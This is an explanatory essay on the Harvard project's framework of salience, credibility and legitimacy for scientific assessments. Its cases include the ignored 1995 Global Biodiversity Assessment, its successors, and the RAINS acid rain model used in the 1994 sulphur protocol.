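# Salience, Credibility and Legitimacy: When Scientific Assessments Influence Decisions

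## The Harvard project and its three conditions for influence

A scientific assessment is an organised effort to gather and judge expert knowledge and present it in a form that ministers, treaty negotiators, companies, farmers and other decision makers can use. The best-known examples are the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments. Others cover the ozone layer, acid rain, forests, fresh water and the genetic diversity of crops. Some assessments include new research, but many draw only on existing findings.

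Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, add two conditions to that definition. An assessment must be formal enough that an outsider can tell who took part, what they produced and which body issued it. Its results must also be public, which rules out the advice a scientist gives a minister in private. Between the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s, experts completed two or three international assessments a year on climate change, ozone depletion and acid rain alone, and by 2003 large ones were under way on at least a dozen environmental issues. These assessments took a great deal of money and scientists' time, but it was much less clear whether they changed anything.

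### The project and its material

The Global Environmental Assessment project took up that question in the 1990s. It brought together scholars, assessment managers and users for research and training, with funding from the US National Science Foundation. William Clark and David Cash of Harvard's Kennedy School of Government wrote much of its output, often with the political scientist Ronald Mitchell. They wanted to know why some assessments appeared to have considerable influence while others had very little, and whether better design could narrow the gap.

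Existing theories conflicted. In some, policymakers compare the costs and benefits of their options and welcome any information that helps them choose, so an assessment serves to answer their questions. In others, policymakers are short of time and attention and settle for choices that are good enough, and science is one input among many in a long political process. Scholars of international relations tended to be even more pessimistic, because a government has reason to suspect that other governments share information to gain an advantage. None of these theories gave a definite prediction about which assessments would influence decisions. The researchers therefore started from cases and looked for what distinguished influential assessments from the rest.

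The Harvard researchers expected the content of the reports, and the institutions that made them credible, to explain why some assessments influenced decisions and others did not. A review halfway through the work changed their minds. Clark and colleagues concluded that, in almost every case, they should study the social process around the report rather than the report itself. In that process, scientists, officials and interested groups spent months or years choosing questions, arguing over data and learning from one another. Cash and Clark (2001) point out in *From Science to Policy* that identical findings would have a different effect coming from the IPCC, the US Department of Energy or Greenpeace, and that the choice of host also determines which experts and officials talk to each other and who has the final say. The researchers were also surprised to find that credibility explained only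 part of the difference in influence. Potential users also had to see an assessment as relevant to their decisions and fairly produced.

The case authors then went back to their cases to look for all three qualities. Many of the cases that illustrate the framework also suggested it, which limits how much they can support it. The researchers were open about this, saying that they were exploring propositions rather than testing hypotheses and that they hoped others would do the testing.

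*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, a Kennedy School working paper by Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), gives the fullest definitions of the three conditions. It grew out of the assessment project and a successor programme on science for sustainable development. It draws on a literature review, workshops with practitioners in Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas, and four comparative case studies: groundwater in the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasting in the Pacific and southern Africa, international crop breeding, and North Atlantic fisheries. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, a short article by Cash, Clark and colleagues (2003) in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, presented the argument to a wider scientific readership.

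MIT Press then published the project's main book, *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), edited by Mitchell, Clark and colleagues. It has nine case chapters. Two follow international agendas on climate change and the safety of genetically modified organisms. Four examine how countries or blocs of countries responded to assessments or used them in negotiation. The last three are local, covering coastal managers in Maine and Hawai'i, farmers in Zimbabwe and water users on the High Plains. The closing chapter, *Information and Influence* by Mitchell, Clark and Cash (2006), synthesizes the findings. All the material is environmental, and some of it, such as the High Plains chapter, does not concern a global assessment. The editors included that chapter as an analogy because it let them observe closely how information moves between scales.

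### Influence is rare and mostly indirect

Influential assessments turned out to be the exception. Cash and Clark wrote of a "disturbingly high ratio of ineffective to effective assessments". Their opening example was the Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995, which the parties to the biodiversity treaty largely ignored. The ratio is an impression from many cases, as nobody in the project counted all assessments and calculated a success rate.

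Whether an assessment is judged influential also depends on how influence is defined. The researchers first defined it as governments and other actors adopting policies they would not otherwise have adopted. That definition proved too narrow, because years can pass between a finding and a law, and much else happens in that time. They therefore looked for changes across the whole issue domain: the people and organisations that deal with one policy problem over many years, their goals, beliefs and resources, the institutions that govern their dealings, and the terms in which they argue. An assessment can improve the environment only by first changing something in that domain.

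An assessment can influence a debate in three main ways. It can change who takes part, by building networks of scientists around a problem and drawing in new groups. It can also change what the participants discuss. In her chapter of the 2006 book, Wendy Torrance follows climate assessments from the 1970s to the 1990s and asks why one of them, from a 1985 meeting in Villach, Austria, transformed the policy debate when earlier ones had not. The Villach assessment helped move the greenhouse effect from the scientific agenda to the political one. Finally, an assessment can change how people frame the problem, or fail because they do not share its framing. Aarti Gupta studied the negotiation of the Cartagena Protocol, the 2000 treaty on moving genetically modified organisms across borders. She found that agreement on how to produce and exchange safety information depended on first settling whether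 the organisms posed an environmental problem and, if so, what kind.

Changes in policy and behaviour come later, if at all. Susanne Moser found that projections of sea-level rise had little direct effect on coastal management in Maine and Hawai'i, but contributed over time to changes in how both states dealt with the issue. A researcher looking only for new regulations would have recorded a failure in both states. However, the wider definition of influence makes it harder to say what an assessment caused, because issue domains change all the time for unrelated reasons. Separating an assessment's effects from other changes required judgment, and the case studies differ in how much they attribute to the assessment. Liliana Andonova attributes the different responses of Polish and Bulgarian actors to the way the European Union and the World Bank had their assessments done. Torrance gives political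 context a large role alongside content. Stacy VanDeveer, writing on acid rain in Central and Eastern Europe, attributes the growing influence of assessments mainly to political change in the region and much less to changes in the assessments.

### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

The 2002 paper introduces the three qualities through deliberately simple situations, which it calls caricatures. Each shows a different way good science can go unused.

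Salience is how relevant a given user finds an assessment to the choices that user faces. Later authors often call it "relevance". Scientists and decision makers often work in different institutions with different rules and rewards. Left alone, a scientist will choose questions that colleagues find interesting and that available methods can answer, and there is no reason to expect these to be the questions a decision maker faces. Unless the two communicate, the answers will probably be useless to the decision maker. For example, a forecast of total seasonal rainfall leaves out much of what a farmer needs to know, such as when the rains will start, which plants tolerate drought, and when to plant them.

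An assessment's salience depends on its timing and scale as well as its subject. An issue may interest only a few specialists for years, then rise suddenly onto the political agenda and drop off it a few years later. An analysis of policy options that appears before the rise has no audience with the power to choose among them. Cash and Clark suspected, on what they admitted was limited evidence, that too many such analyses were being produced. They also saw organisers make a mistake after the rise, by keeping to a global format when the people who now wanted information worked at the national or regional level.

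A second scientist, from another discipline or another part of the world, might report different findings and recommend something else. If both scientists address the decision maker's question, both are offering salient advice, and the decision maker has to work out whom to believe. An assessment is credible to a given user if that user believes it meets standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy. Other things being equal, the more credible expert will have more influence. An assessment can lose credibility because of poor checking of its technical arguments, an unresolved dispute about what counts as evidence, or an apparent mismatch between the body of a report and its summary for policymakers.

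Legitimacy becomes an issue when one scientist serves two decision makers, such as ministers of countries that share a river. Someone must decide whether the study will count lost harvests upstream or lost fisheries downstream, and whether a new dam is among the options. Each minister can see that these choices favour one side. Legitimacy is whether a given user believes an assessment was produced fairly, without bias and with that user's concerns considered. It differs from credibility because a minister may accept every figure in the study and still refuse to act on it, on the ground that the other side chose the questions. Cash and colleagues regularly see this in assessments that span rich and poor countries, where officials in a developing country may find the results relevant and sound but remain unmoved because they think nobody considered their views.

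Real policy problems involve many scientists, many decision makers and several issues at once, so the three difficulties arise together. The situations are teaching devices and are not evidence in themselves, but they show why the researchers stopped treating credibility as sufficient. In the familiar model of science advice, experts work apart from decision makers, submit to peer review and hand over a report. This addresses the rivalry between the two scientists but does little for the farmer who needs a planting date or the minister who had no part in setting the questions.

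### Judgments that each audience makes

The Harvard researchers call salience, credibility and legitimacy attributions, meaning that they are judgments made by each audience rather than fixed properties of a report. An assessment can therefore only be called credible to a particular audience. Cash and colleagues illustrate this with the example of a falling water table. State officials may find a water plan salient because it allocates water well across the whole state, credible because the state geological survey did the work and outside experts reviewed it, and legitimate because the state owns the water. Local landowners may find that the same plan ignores their concerns, doubt it because they think the geologists do not know the ground, and consider it illegitimate because nobody consulted them about rules that affect their livelihoods.

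Most users want an assessment because they cannot check the science themselves, so they judge its credibility indirectly. They look at how the work was done, and discount it if they think interests rather than evidence decided the result. They also look for people they recognise as experts and organisations that have been right before. Agreement among scientists adds credibility, so opponents of an assessment's implications draw attention to whatever disagreement and uncertainty they can find. Credibility can also grow or shrink with experience, since the users of a forecast eventually learn whether it came true. Users judge legitimacy by who took part, who did not, how the organisers made that choice, and how they produced, checked and released the results.

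People are readier to find information salient, credible or legitimate when others already do, and trust can pass along a chain. Cash and Clark note that few farmers read full IPCC reports. Farmers learn about climate change from agricultural advisers, local universities, seed companies and local media that they have come to trust on other matters. Those sources have trusted sources of their own, and the chain may lead back to the IPCC. An assessment can therefore reach people who have never heard of it, provided that each source in the chain finds it worth passing on.

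Cash and Clark argue that an assessment's influence depends partly on its users' interest, capacity and openness, which are beyond the assessors' control. Decision makers must want to hear about the subject. They need staff and expertise to follow a long technical process, which many poorer governments lack. They also need to live in a society open enough for several independent channels to reinforce the message. The researchers thought the most effective assessments spent much time negotiating with potential users over which questions those users most urgently wanted answered.

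### Thresholds

Cash and colleagues hold that efforts to connect knowledge with action work only if several audiences at once find them sufficiently salient, credible and legitimate. Each quality has a threshold below which an audience disregards the assessment, and a serious failing in one can deprive a study of influence even if it does well in the other two. According to the 2006 book, clearing all three thresholds "appeared to be a necessary, but not sufficient, condition" for influence. The framework is therefore better at explaining why assessments fail than at predicting that any will succeed. A government that has already committed itself to a policy, for example, may ignore an assessment that it finds relevant, sound and fair.

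"Salience, Credibility and Legitimacy" expects organisers to trade a little of one quality for more of another, so strength in one may partly make up for weakness in another, as long as none falls below its minimum. It gives no formula or scale for this, so the scores below are invented for illustration. Two ministries rate two assessments of the same drought risk from 0 to 10 on each quality, and the minimum for every quality is 4. Leading specialists from a few rich countries wrote Assessment A, and a more mixed panel using simpler methods wrote Assessment B.

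| Assessment | Audience | Salience | Credibility | Legitimacy | Mean | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Environment ministry, rich country | 8 | 10 | 9 | 9.0 | Passes |
| A | Agriculture ministry, poor country | 7 | 9 | 2 | 6.0 | Fails on legitimacy |
| B | Environment ministry, rich country | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | Passes |
| B | Agriculture ministry, poor country | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5.3 | Passes |

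Assessment A has a higher mean score than B with both audiences, and 7.5 overall against B's 5.7. It still fails in the agriculture ministry, where B passes, because officials there regard A as the work of outsiders who never consulted them. More peer review would not help, since A's credibility score is already 9. If the officials had given A a 5 for legitimacy, its high credibility might well have been enough for it to pass. If drought policy needs both ministries, only B is useful.

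The result depends on where the minimum lies. If the agriculture ministry insisted on a 6 for legitimacy, B would fail there as well. Cash and colleagues say that thresholds differ between issues and shift as an issue develops. The US National Assessment of climate change, for example, began by assembling regional groups of interested parties to settle its scope and agenda, which served salience and legitimacy, and only afterwards turned to narrower expert analysis for credibility. Cash and colleagues do not try to say where a threshold lies in a given case. An assessor therefore has no target, and an analyst may infer that a threshold was missed from the failure it was supposed to explain. Critics of the framework would take up this weakness.

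### Trading one quality for another

The three qualities affect one another, so an assessor can't just raise each in turn. A step that improves one often damages another, though it can also improve both. For each pair, the table gives one reason the two qualities can conflict and one reason they can improve together, following Cash and colleagues.

| Pair | Why a gain in one can cost the other | Why the two can rise together |
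|---|---|---|
| Salience and credibility | When decision makers help to set the questions, the science can look politically tainted | People who know the place supply local facts that outside experts lack |
| Salience and legitimacy | Admitting more groups for fairness can shift the questions away from what the intended user needs | Users who help to set the agenda find their own concerns in it and regard the process as partly theirs |
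| Credibility and legitimacy | Restricting membership to mainstream experts shuts out sceptics and other affected groups | Scientists from countries previously left out bring missing knowledge and make the process fairer |

Crop breeding shows several of these at work. The International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center (CIMMYT) belongs to the network of research centres behind the "green revolution" in farm yields. Breeders in conventional programmes kept farmers out of their trials because they could not standardise experiments that involved farmers and feared for their scientific credibility. Other scientists still found the research credible, but the crops often did not suit local soils and growing conditions, taste or store as farmers wanted, or fit the way they ran their land. Farmers had taken no part in the research and also did not regard the process as legitimate. CIMMYT responded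 by trying several divisions of labour, ranging from farmers breeding on their own to scientists breeding on their own, with three shared arrangements in between. When the 2002 paper appeared, it was too early to say which worked best, so the case is good evidence of the problem but does not yet show that any of these arrangements solves it.

The scope of an assessment raises the same difficulty, though less obviously. In the 1990s many specialists favoured studies that covered everything from a problem's cause to its economic damage and the policies that might reduce it. Cash and Clark agree that this can raise salience, because decision makers care more about costs than about chemistry. But forecasts of future emissions and economic losses rest on more disputed knowledge than the natural science does, and doubts about them can weaken the credibility of the whole assessment. Legitimacy also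 suffers, which Cash and Clark thought was the least appreciated drawback. Parties who can agree on how to study the link between emissions and environmental change find it much harder to agree on which future emissions to assume, which policies to consider, and how to compare losses in different countries, because each of those choices affects somebody's interests. Cash and Clark therefore consider it very hard to build a single comprehensive assessment that satisfies everyone, and put more hope in assessments tailored to particular users and tied to a shared base of science.

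Wider participation can bring in knowledge and goodwill or suspicion and distraction, and the framework alone does not predict which. Much depends on who joins. When the users, the experts and the people affected are the same, as when farmers help to study how the climate affects their own district, one decision about membership can serve salience, credibility and legitimacy together. Usually they are different people. Cash and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to boundary work, which means drawing, maintaining and crossing the line between science and decision making, and to how well an organisation manages it. An intermediary can bring users' questions to the scientists while leaving the scientists in charge of methods and peer review. How closely scientists and decision makers should work together, which later literature calls embeddedness, remains a matter of judgment in each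 case. Cash and colleagues acknowledged that they had found no successful formula for striking this balance. They claimed only that people who deliberately attempt it are more likely to influence action than people who ignore the problem.

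## The Global Biodiversity Assessment: a large report that its audience ignored

Governments opened the Convention on Biological Diversity for signature at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. The treaty aims to conserve species, genes and ecosystems, to use them sustainably, and to share the benefits of genetic resources fairly. Unlike the ozone and climate treaties, it did not follow a comprehensive scientific review. Scientists wrote the Global Biodiversity Assessment to fill that gap, and it became the Harvard project's standard example of sound work that went unused.

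### How scientists produced it

In July 1992, scientific advisers to the Global Environment Facility (GEF), which funds environmental projects in developing countries, recommended that the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) review current knowledge across the whole field of biodiversity. UNEP approved the project in May 1993 and appointed a steering group, which included experts from the World Resources Institute, a research group. The institute's web page *Global Biodiversity Assessment* describes thirteen teams working with some 300 authors from over 50 countries. Several hundred scientists from more than 80 countries reviewed parts of the text.

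UNEP said the assessment involved over 1,500 scientists and experts. In *The Response of the International Scientific Community to the Challenge of Biodiversity*, Hawksworth (1997), who had coordinated one of the sections, counted 385 contributors and 536 reviewers. His total of 1,003 scientists includes some people more than once. The GEF contributed $3.1 million, but an independent review it commissioned put the true cost at nearly $19 million, about six times as much.

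The finished Global Biodiversity Assessment had 1,140 pages. It estimated that the Earth holds 13 to 14 million species, of which scientists had described about 1.75 million, and also covered extinction rates, ecosystem functions, economic values and conservation methods. It did not analyse international policies or make recommendations. Hawksworth defends the lack of recommendations on the ground that the task was to assess existing knowledge, and adds that not everyone appreciated this.

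The editors also wrote a short version for officials, UNEP's *Summary for Policy-Makers* (1995). According to a notice in it, the contents do not necessarily reflect the views of UNEP or the GEF and are not an official record. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, but they did not do so for this one.

UNEP launched the report in Jakarta on 14 November 1995, at the second meeting of the parties, the countries that had ratified the treaty. The meeting ran from 6 to 17 November, so a delegate who first saw the report at its launch had three days left to use it.

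### What the parties did with it

Specialists admired the report. Raustiala and Victor (1996), in *Biodiversity Since Rio*, a review of the treaty's first years, rated it perhaps the most impressive product of the biodiversity regime. Cash and Clark found that it nevertheless had no influence on the political agenda for conservation. One scientist who had worked on it later said that it "sank like a lead balloon". Countries did not use it as a source-book for their own programmes, and some, particularly in the developing world, were hostile to it.

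The evidence for this neglect is thinner than the Harvard papers suggest. Both cite Raustiala and Victor in support, who wrote within six months of the launch and do not say that the parties ignored the assessment. Their article does show what the parties were busy with instead. The claim of neglect rests mainly on what participants and critics said in later years.

The parties did take some formal notice. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on United Nations environmental talks, lists a review of the "assessment of biological diversity made in 1995" among the 1996 tasks of the treaty's scientific advisory body, which is open to every party. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *SBSTTA 2 Recommendation II/1* shows that the body merged this item with two others, on monitoring and on indicators. According to the Bulletin, the body asked for guidelines, a core set of indicators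 and help for developing countries in applying them.

The parties also endorsed a periodic report of their own, the *Global Biodiversity Outlook*. According to the Belgian website biodiv.be, they wanted it to summarize the state of biodiversity only briefly and to report how the treaty's decisions were being carried out. Their first national reports were due in 1997. Officials seem to have wanted tools for preparing these reports, and updates on the treaty's progress, more than a long review of the science.

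Hawksworth's account contains one possible sign of influence. The assessment had found that only 6,989 specialists published new scientific names for organisms in 1992, and in 1996 the parties backed a global initiative to train and support such specialists. But biologists had been complaining about the shortage for more than 50 years, so the parties might well have backed the initiative even without the assessment.

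### Whose questions, and who had asked

The assessment's lack of salience is its easiest failing to document. Raustiala and Victor describe a treaty that meant different things to different governments. Industrialised countries wanted conservation, while developing countries, which held most of the world's species, also wanted money, technology and a share of the profits that foreign companies made from their plants. The Indian neem tree, for instance, was the source of more than 50 US patents, and campaigners were challenging some of them, arguing that they covered age-old Indian techniques.

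The most contested item in Jakarta was a protocol on the safety of genetically modified organisms, especially their movement across borders. Developing countries had pressed for one since the treaty's adoption, but the United States and others had resisted. The parties agreed to negotiate it, and the Third World Network, a campaigning organisation, hailed "a major victory for the South". Raustiala and Victor found that the assessment devoted nine pages to modified organisms and did not mention cross-border movement. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 6–17 November 1995* (1995) lists other key decisions of the meeting, including the location of the secretariat, the budget and the funding mechanism. The assessment's thousand pages on the state of biodiversity science contained little that helped with any of these.

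Raustiala and Victor instead took those nine pages as a sign that modified organisms posed little threat to biodiversity and that the parties were wasting time on a side issue while neglecting forests and invasive species. If they were right, the assessment was short on salience partly because its authors understood the problem better than their audience did. The authors could have made it more relevant by writing more about a subject they considered minor. They could also have tried to change the delegates' minds about what mattered, but only if the delegates paid attention to the assessment.

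The assessment's scale was also a problem, because national governments and local authorities make the most important decisions about conservation. Cash and Clark fault the report for treating biodiversity at the global level without connecting it to the risks that particular places faced or to what people there could do about them.

The assessment's timing also affected how governments saw it. Cash and Clark write that it began between the parties' first and second meetings, but it began well before the first, according to UNEP's dates for the project and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's dates for the treaty.

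| Date | The assessment | The treaty |
|---|---|---|
| June 1992 | | Opens for signature |
| July 1992 | GEF advisers propose it | |
| May 1993 | UNEP approves it | |
| December 1993 | | Comes into force |
| Early 1994 | Sponsors settle the funding | |
| November–December 1994 | | Parties meet for the first time |
| November 1995 | UNEP launches the report | Parties meet for the second time |

The parties could not have commissioned the assessment, because it began in May 1993, eighteen months before they first met. The treaty also gave the job of assessing the state of biodiversity to its own advisory body, so UNEP's report came to governments from outside that body. By contrast, the 1985 ozone assessment appeared when the main participants in a future treaty were looking for an authoritative review.

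UNEP kept the project apart from the treaty talks to protect the science from politics. Cash and Clark see the report's lack of relevance as one consequence of that separation. Governments could also feel slighted because they had not been consulted. One critic said that "the scientific community just decided we needed this and did it".

The two Harvard papers emphasise different reasons for the failure. Cash and colleagues attribute it to a lack of salience, because the parties had little interest in the questions the assessors asked. Cash and Clark, writing a year earlier, also criticise the report as irrelevant, but they give much more weight to legitimacy. In their account, some parties refused to accept any outside scientific assessment, while the organisers assumed that an independent one would be welcome. Neither paper treats credibility as the problem, and Cash and Clark note that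 the report was "state of the art" by Western standards.

The two diagnoses imply different remedies. If the report mainly lacked salience, the editors could have added chapters on patents and modified organisms. If it mainly lacked legitimacy, those chapters might have made things worse, because governments would have seen outsiders passing judgment on their disputes.

The dispute over forests suggests that legitimacy was at least as important. Raustiala and Victor report that Brazil, Malaysia and other countries with large tropical forests were deeply suspicious of international attention to resources they considered their own. An account of forest loss was highly relevant to those governments, but they did not want it from an international body. Including authors from over 50 countries could not solve this, because those scientists did not represent their governments. Both Harvard papers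 rely on published accounts of the case rather than interviews with delegates. The decision to proceed without the governments also damaged both salience and legitimacy, so the case cannot show how the parties would have received the same report if they had asked for it.

### One report or a series

UNEP published the Global Biodiversity Assessment only once, and the Harvard project came to think that this alone would have limited its influence. The 2006 book reports little evidence that one-off assessments have much influence. When a body repeated its assessment, five to ten years often passed between the first report and the ones that decision makers cited.

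The researchers base their explanation on their view of assessment as a social process. Scientists and officials who work on a first report get to know one another, and later findings spread through the network they have formed. Scientists also learn which questions officials can act on, and governments train people who can follow a technical review. Users come to trust the process as they see earlier findings survive criticism. A one-off project builds these relationships, skills and trust, then disbands just as they become useful.

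Permanent bodies, however, can become rigid, keeping the questions and procedures that suited their first users after the problem has changed. The same senior experts may also return for round after round until the network is closed to newcomers, which reduces its legitimacy among everyone outside it and may also reduce its credibility.

The finding needs some caution because repetition may be a result of influence as well as a cause. Sponsors are more likely to pay for another round of an assessment that governments already value. Public concern may also grow over ten years whatever the assessors do. Even so, the delay matters in judging the 1995 report. Elizabeth Dowdeswell, UNEP's executive director, said at the launch that it could be the starting point for future assessments within the framework of the treaty. By the Harvard project's estimate, a first report published in 1995 might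 not have had much effect until some time between 2000 and 2005, and by then it would have needed successors.

A series of assessments also gives its organisers a reason to study their mistakes. The GEF commissioned an independent review of the Global Biodiversity Assessment, but there was no second edition, so other people had to apply the lessons in a new project.

### What biodiversity assessors changed

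That project began in May 1998, when the World Resources Institute, UNEP, the World Bank and the United Nations Development Programme met to plan their next joint report. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment's *History of the Millennium Assessment* credits the idea to a proposal by Walter Reid, then a vice president of the institute. The four organisations first agreed on a pilot study of the world's ecosystems and a round of consultation that could lead to a full assessment. Kofi Annan, the United Nations Secretary-General, called for the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment in 2000, and work started the following year.

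To avoid producing another uninvited report, the organisers of the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment designed it around the needs of four treaties, on biodiversity, desertification, wetlands and migratory species. According to IPBES's account, *Millennium Ecosystem Assessment*, all four formally endorsed it, and governments and experts reviewed the findings in two rounds. The organisers also changed the central question to how ecosystem change would affect human well-being, which gave ministries of agriculture or development a reason to read the answer. About 30 percent of the 1,400 scientists came from developing countries, and much of the work took place locally in those countries.

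The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity treated the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment quite differently from the Global Biodiversity Assessment. In 2005, when its main reports came out, the convention's scientific advisory body adopted a separate recommendation on what the findings implied for the treaty's future work. This is good evidence that the intended audience was now paying attention, though it doesn't show whether any country changed its conservation policy. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment was also a one-off, and its network faced the same risk of dispersing.

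Governments addressed that in 2012 by founding a permanent body, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES). Member governments choose its topics, nominate experts and approve each summary for policymakers line by line. They also provided for the platform to review its own work, and an outside panel reported on its first work programme in 2019.

The treaty's parties have responded to IPBES faster than the five-to-ten-year pattern would suggest. IPBES published its assessment of pollinators in 2016, and that December the parties adopted a decision on what the assessment meant for their work. Their 2022 agreement, the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, opens by citing the 2019 IPBES global assessment as evidence that biodiversity is deteriorating worldwide. However, IPBES could build on networks left by the Millennium Ecosystem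 Assessment, and its reports went to governments that had asked for them.

These responses are strong evidence that the redesign gained the assessors an audience. They don't show which change was responsible, because IPBES combined permanence, government control and a new choice of topics, and public concern about biodiversity was rising at the same time. Evidence of an effect on conservation is much weaker. The parties set twenty targets for 2020, and the *Global Biodiversity Outlook* published that year found that the world had fully met none of them.

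## Acid rain models in Europe and cod assessments in Newfoundland: how close to stand to the decision maker

The Harvard researchers had evidence both for and against assessors working as closely as possible with the people who will use their findings. Biodiversity assessors gained an audience after they began working with governments instead of apart from them. But in Newfoundland, scientists inside the Canadian fisheries department assessed the cod stock, the department relied on their work, and the fishery collapsed.

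The project calls this closeness embeddedness, meaning how far the organisation that will use an assessment also carries it out or controls it. A scientific committee inside a ministry is deeply embedded. If we apply the term outside the Harvard cases, a team that assesses the risks of its own company's AI models would also be deeply embedded. An academy of sciences that chooses its own questions is hardly embedded.

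Frank Alcock's paper for the project, *Embeddedness and Influence*, describes the risks of placing an assessment too close to decision makers or too far from them. An assessment embedded in an organisation often has influence there, but outsiders tend to suspect that it serves its host, so too much embeddedness reduces its legitimacy and often its credibility. An assessment made at a distance arouses less suspicion, but too much distance reduces its salience, because decision makers may find it irrelevant or push it aside when its conclusions conflict with their objectives. Cash and colleagues add that close ties do most harm when outsiders already regard the host organisation as politicised.

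### How the RAINS model works

Power stations that burn coal and oil release sulphur dioxide, which the wind can carry for hundreds of kilometres before it falls as acid. By the 1970s Scandinavian scientists were blaming foreign emissions for the death of fish in their lakes. In 1979 countries from both sides of the Cold War signed the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution, which set no limits but gave them a forum for negotiating some. Their first sulphur protocol, in 1985, required every member to cut its emissions, or the amount crossing its borders, by at least 30 percent between 1980 and 1993. Britain and Poland, two of the largest emitters, did not join. The flat rate was simple, but it did not depend on where the sulphur fell, how much harm it did there, or what the cuts would cost.

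The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, built a model that could deal with all three, called Regional Acidification Information and Simulation (RAINS). Scientific organisations from East and West had founded the institute in 1972 to work on shared problems. RAINS starts with each country's emissions, which the modellers calculate by multiplying the fuel that power stations, factories and households burn by its sulphur content, then subtracting what pollution controls remove.

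The next step is transport. The convention's monitoring programme used weather records to calculate how much of each country's sulphur comes down in each square of a grid laid over Europe. The deposition in any one square is then a sum:

D = b + t₁E₁ + t₂E₂ + … + tₙEₙ

E₁ is the first country's emissions, t₁ is the deposition in that square for each tonne the country emits, and so on for all n countries. The term b covers natural sources and others that nobody can assign to a country.

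The modellers compare D with the square's critical load, C, the most deposition its ecosystems can take over the long term without significant harm, as far as scientists know. Thin soil over granite has a low critical load because it neutralises very little acid, while chalky soil has a high one. The modellers then estimate what each country would pay for successive cuts, starting with the cheapest. A computer searches for the combination of national cuts that meets the target in every square at the lowest total cost.

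In parts of Europe, no realistic cut would have brought deposition (D) down to the critical load (C) within a few years, so the negotiators aimed to close part of the gap. Closing 60 percent of it gives a target of T = C + 0.4 × (D − C).

In an example with invented figures, two countries pollute the same group of lakes, where deposition is 20 kilograms of sulphur per hectare a year and the critical load is 10. Closing 60 percent of the gap means reducing deposition by 6, to 14. Country A lies closer, so each tonne it emits does twice as much damage there as a tonne from Country B. Cuts cost less per tonne in Country B.

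| | Country A | Country B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions (thousand tonnes) | 120 | 160 | 280 |
| Deposition at the lakes per thousand tonnes (kg per hectare) | 0.10 | 0.05 | |
| Deposition at the lakes (kg per hectare) | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Cost of cutting a thousand tonnes (million dollars) | 1.00 | 0.75 | |
| Flat 30 percent: cut (thousand tonnes) | 36 | 48 | 84 |
| Flat 30 percent: cost (million dollars) | 36 | 36 | 72 |
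| Least cost: cut (thousand tonnes) | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Least cost: cost (million dollars) | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Both plans reduce deposition by 6 kilograms per hectare. The least-cost plan saves 12 million dollars because reducing deposition on the lakes by one kilogram per hectare costs 10 million in Country A and 15 million in Country B. But A pays 60 million instead of 36 million, and B pays nothing. In practice, the cuts are spread more widely because each further cut costs more than the last and several hundred grid squares have their own targets. Even so, the cheapest plan for Europe can be a bad deal for one country, so each government has a stake in the numbers that go into the model.

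### RAINS in the sulphur negotiations

A task force under the convention regularly brought government delegates and modellers together. Delegates could propose a target or a set of cuts, and the IIASA team would calculate the effect on deposition and the cost to each country. Governments supplied much of the data, including national emissions and maps of critical loads, so a delegate who disliked a result could check what the modellers had assumed about their own country. The task force also compared RAINS with two other models, so nobody had to rely on a single team.

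Governments abandoned the flat rate when they signed a second sulphur protocol in Oslo in June 1994. They began from a RAINS scenario that would close 60 percent of the gap between 1990 deposition and the critical loads, and each country then accepted its own ceiling. Germany promised to cut emissions by 87 percent from 1980 levels by 2005, and Portugal by 3 percent. On the same baseline, Britain promised 80 percent by 2010, Poland 66 percent and Bulgaria 45 percent. The final figures reflected politics as well as the model, because several governments had bargained for smaller cuts or later dates than the scenario implied.

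RAINS changed what the delegates argued about. In 1985 they argued over whether to accept a common percentage cut, and in 1994 over how far each country could depart from a calculated share. Britain and Poland both signed the second protocol. Sulphur emissions also fell steeply in the following years, but this is weaker evidence of the model's influence, because heavy industry had collapsed in Eastern Europe and British power companies were replacing coal with gas for unrelated reasons. Byrne's *1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* (2015), a broad review, found that the convention had on the whole helped states agree on contentious issues and reduce pollution, but also found serious difficulties with participation, funding and the role of domestic groups.

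RAINS was moderately embedded in the policy process. Clark and colleagues list IIASA, where the modellers worked, among independent scientific bodies with close ties to policy. The negotiators set the questions and supplied data, which made the results salient, but no single government controlled the institute. If the British electricity industry or the Swedish environment ministry had run a similar model, it might have produced the same numbers, but the other side would probably have rejected them.

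### The same model inside Poland and Bulgaria

The Harvard researchers found that RAINS had much less influence on domestic policy in Poland and Bulgaria than on the international negotiations, probably partly because domestic officials faced different questions. Negotiators need a national total, but the government that has to meet it must decide which power stations will install scrubbers, who will pay, and what will happen to electricity prices and mining jobs. The transport calculation in RAINS treats a whole country as one source, so it cannot settle these questions.

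Liliana Andonova, then publishing as Liliana Botcheva, puts more weight on who took part. Her paper *Doing is Believing* examines economic assessments of adopting European Union (EU) air-quality law in Poland and Bulgaria. Such rules impose larger costs on some groups than on others, so each has reason to distrust figures another group produced. She argues that people with divergent interests accept an assessment only if its authors consulted them broadly while preparing it. According to Clark and colleagues, her later chapter, *Structure and influence of international assessments*, in the 2006 book covers the whole process from data collection to the final report.

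This suggests why a model could succeed in Geneva, where the convention has its secretariat, and make little difference in Warsaw or Sofia. The convention gave national delegates a part in the work, but a power company or an economics ministry would not feel represented merely because its country had a delegate. RAINS was fairly well embedded in the convention but hardly at all in Polish or Bulgarian politics. Embeddedness, like salience, credibility and legitimacy, therefore has to be judged separately for each user. However, Andonova's evidence comes from only two countries and concerns the economic assessments more than RAINS.

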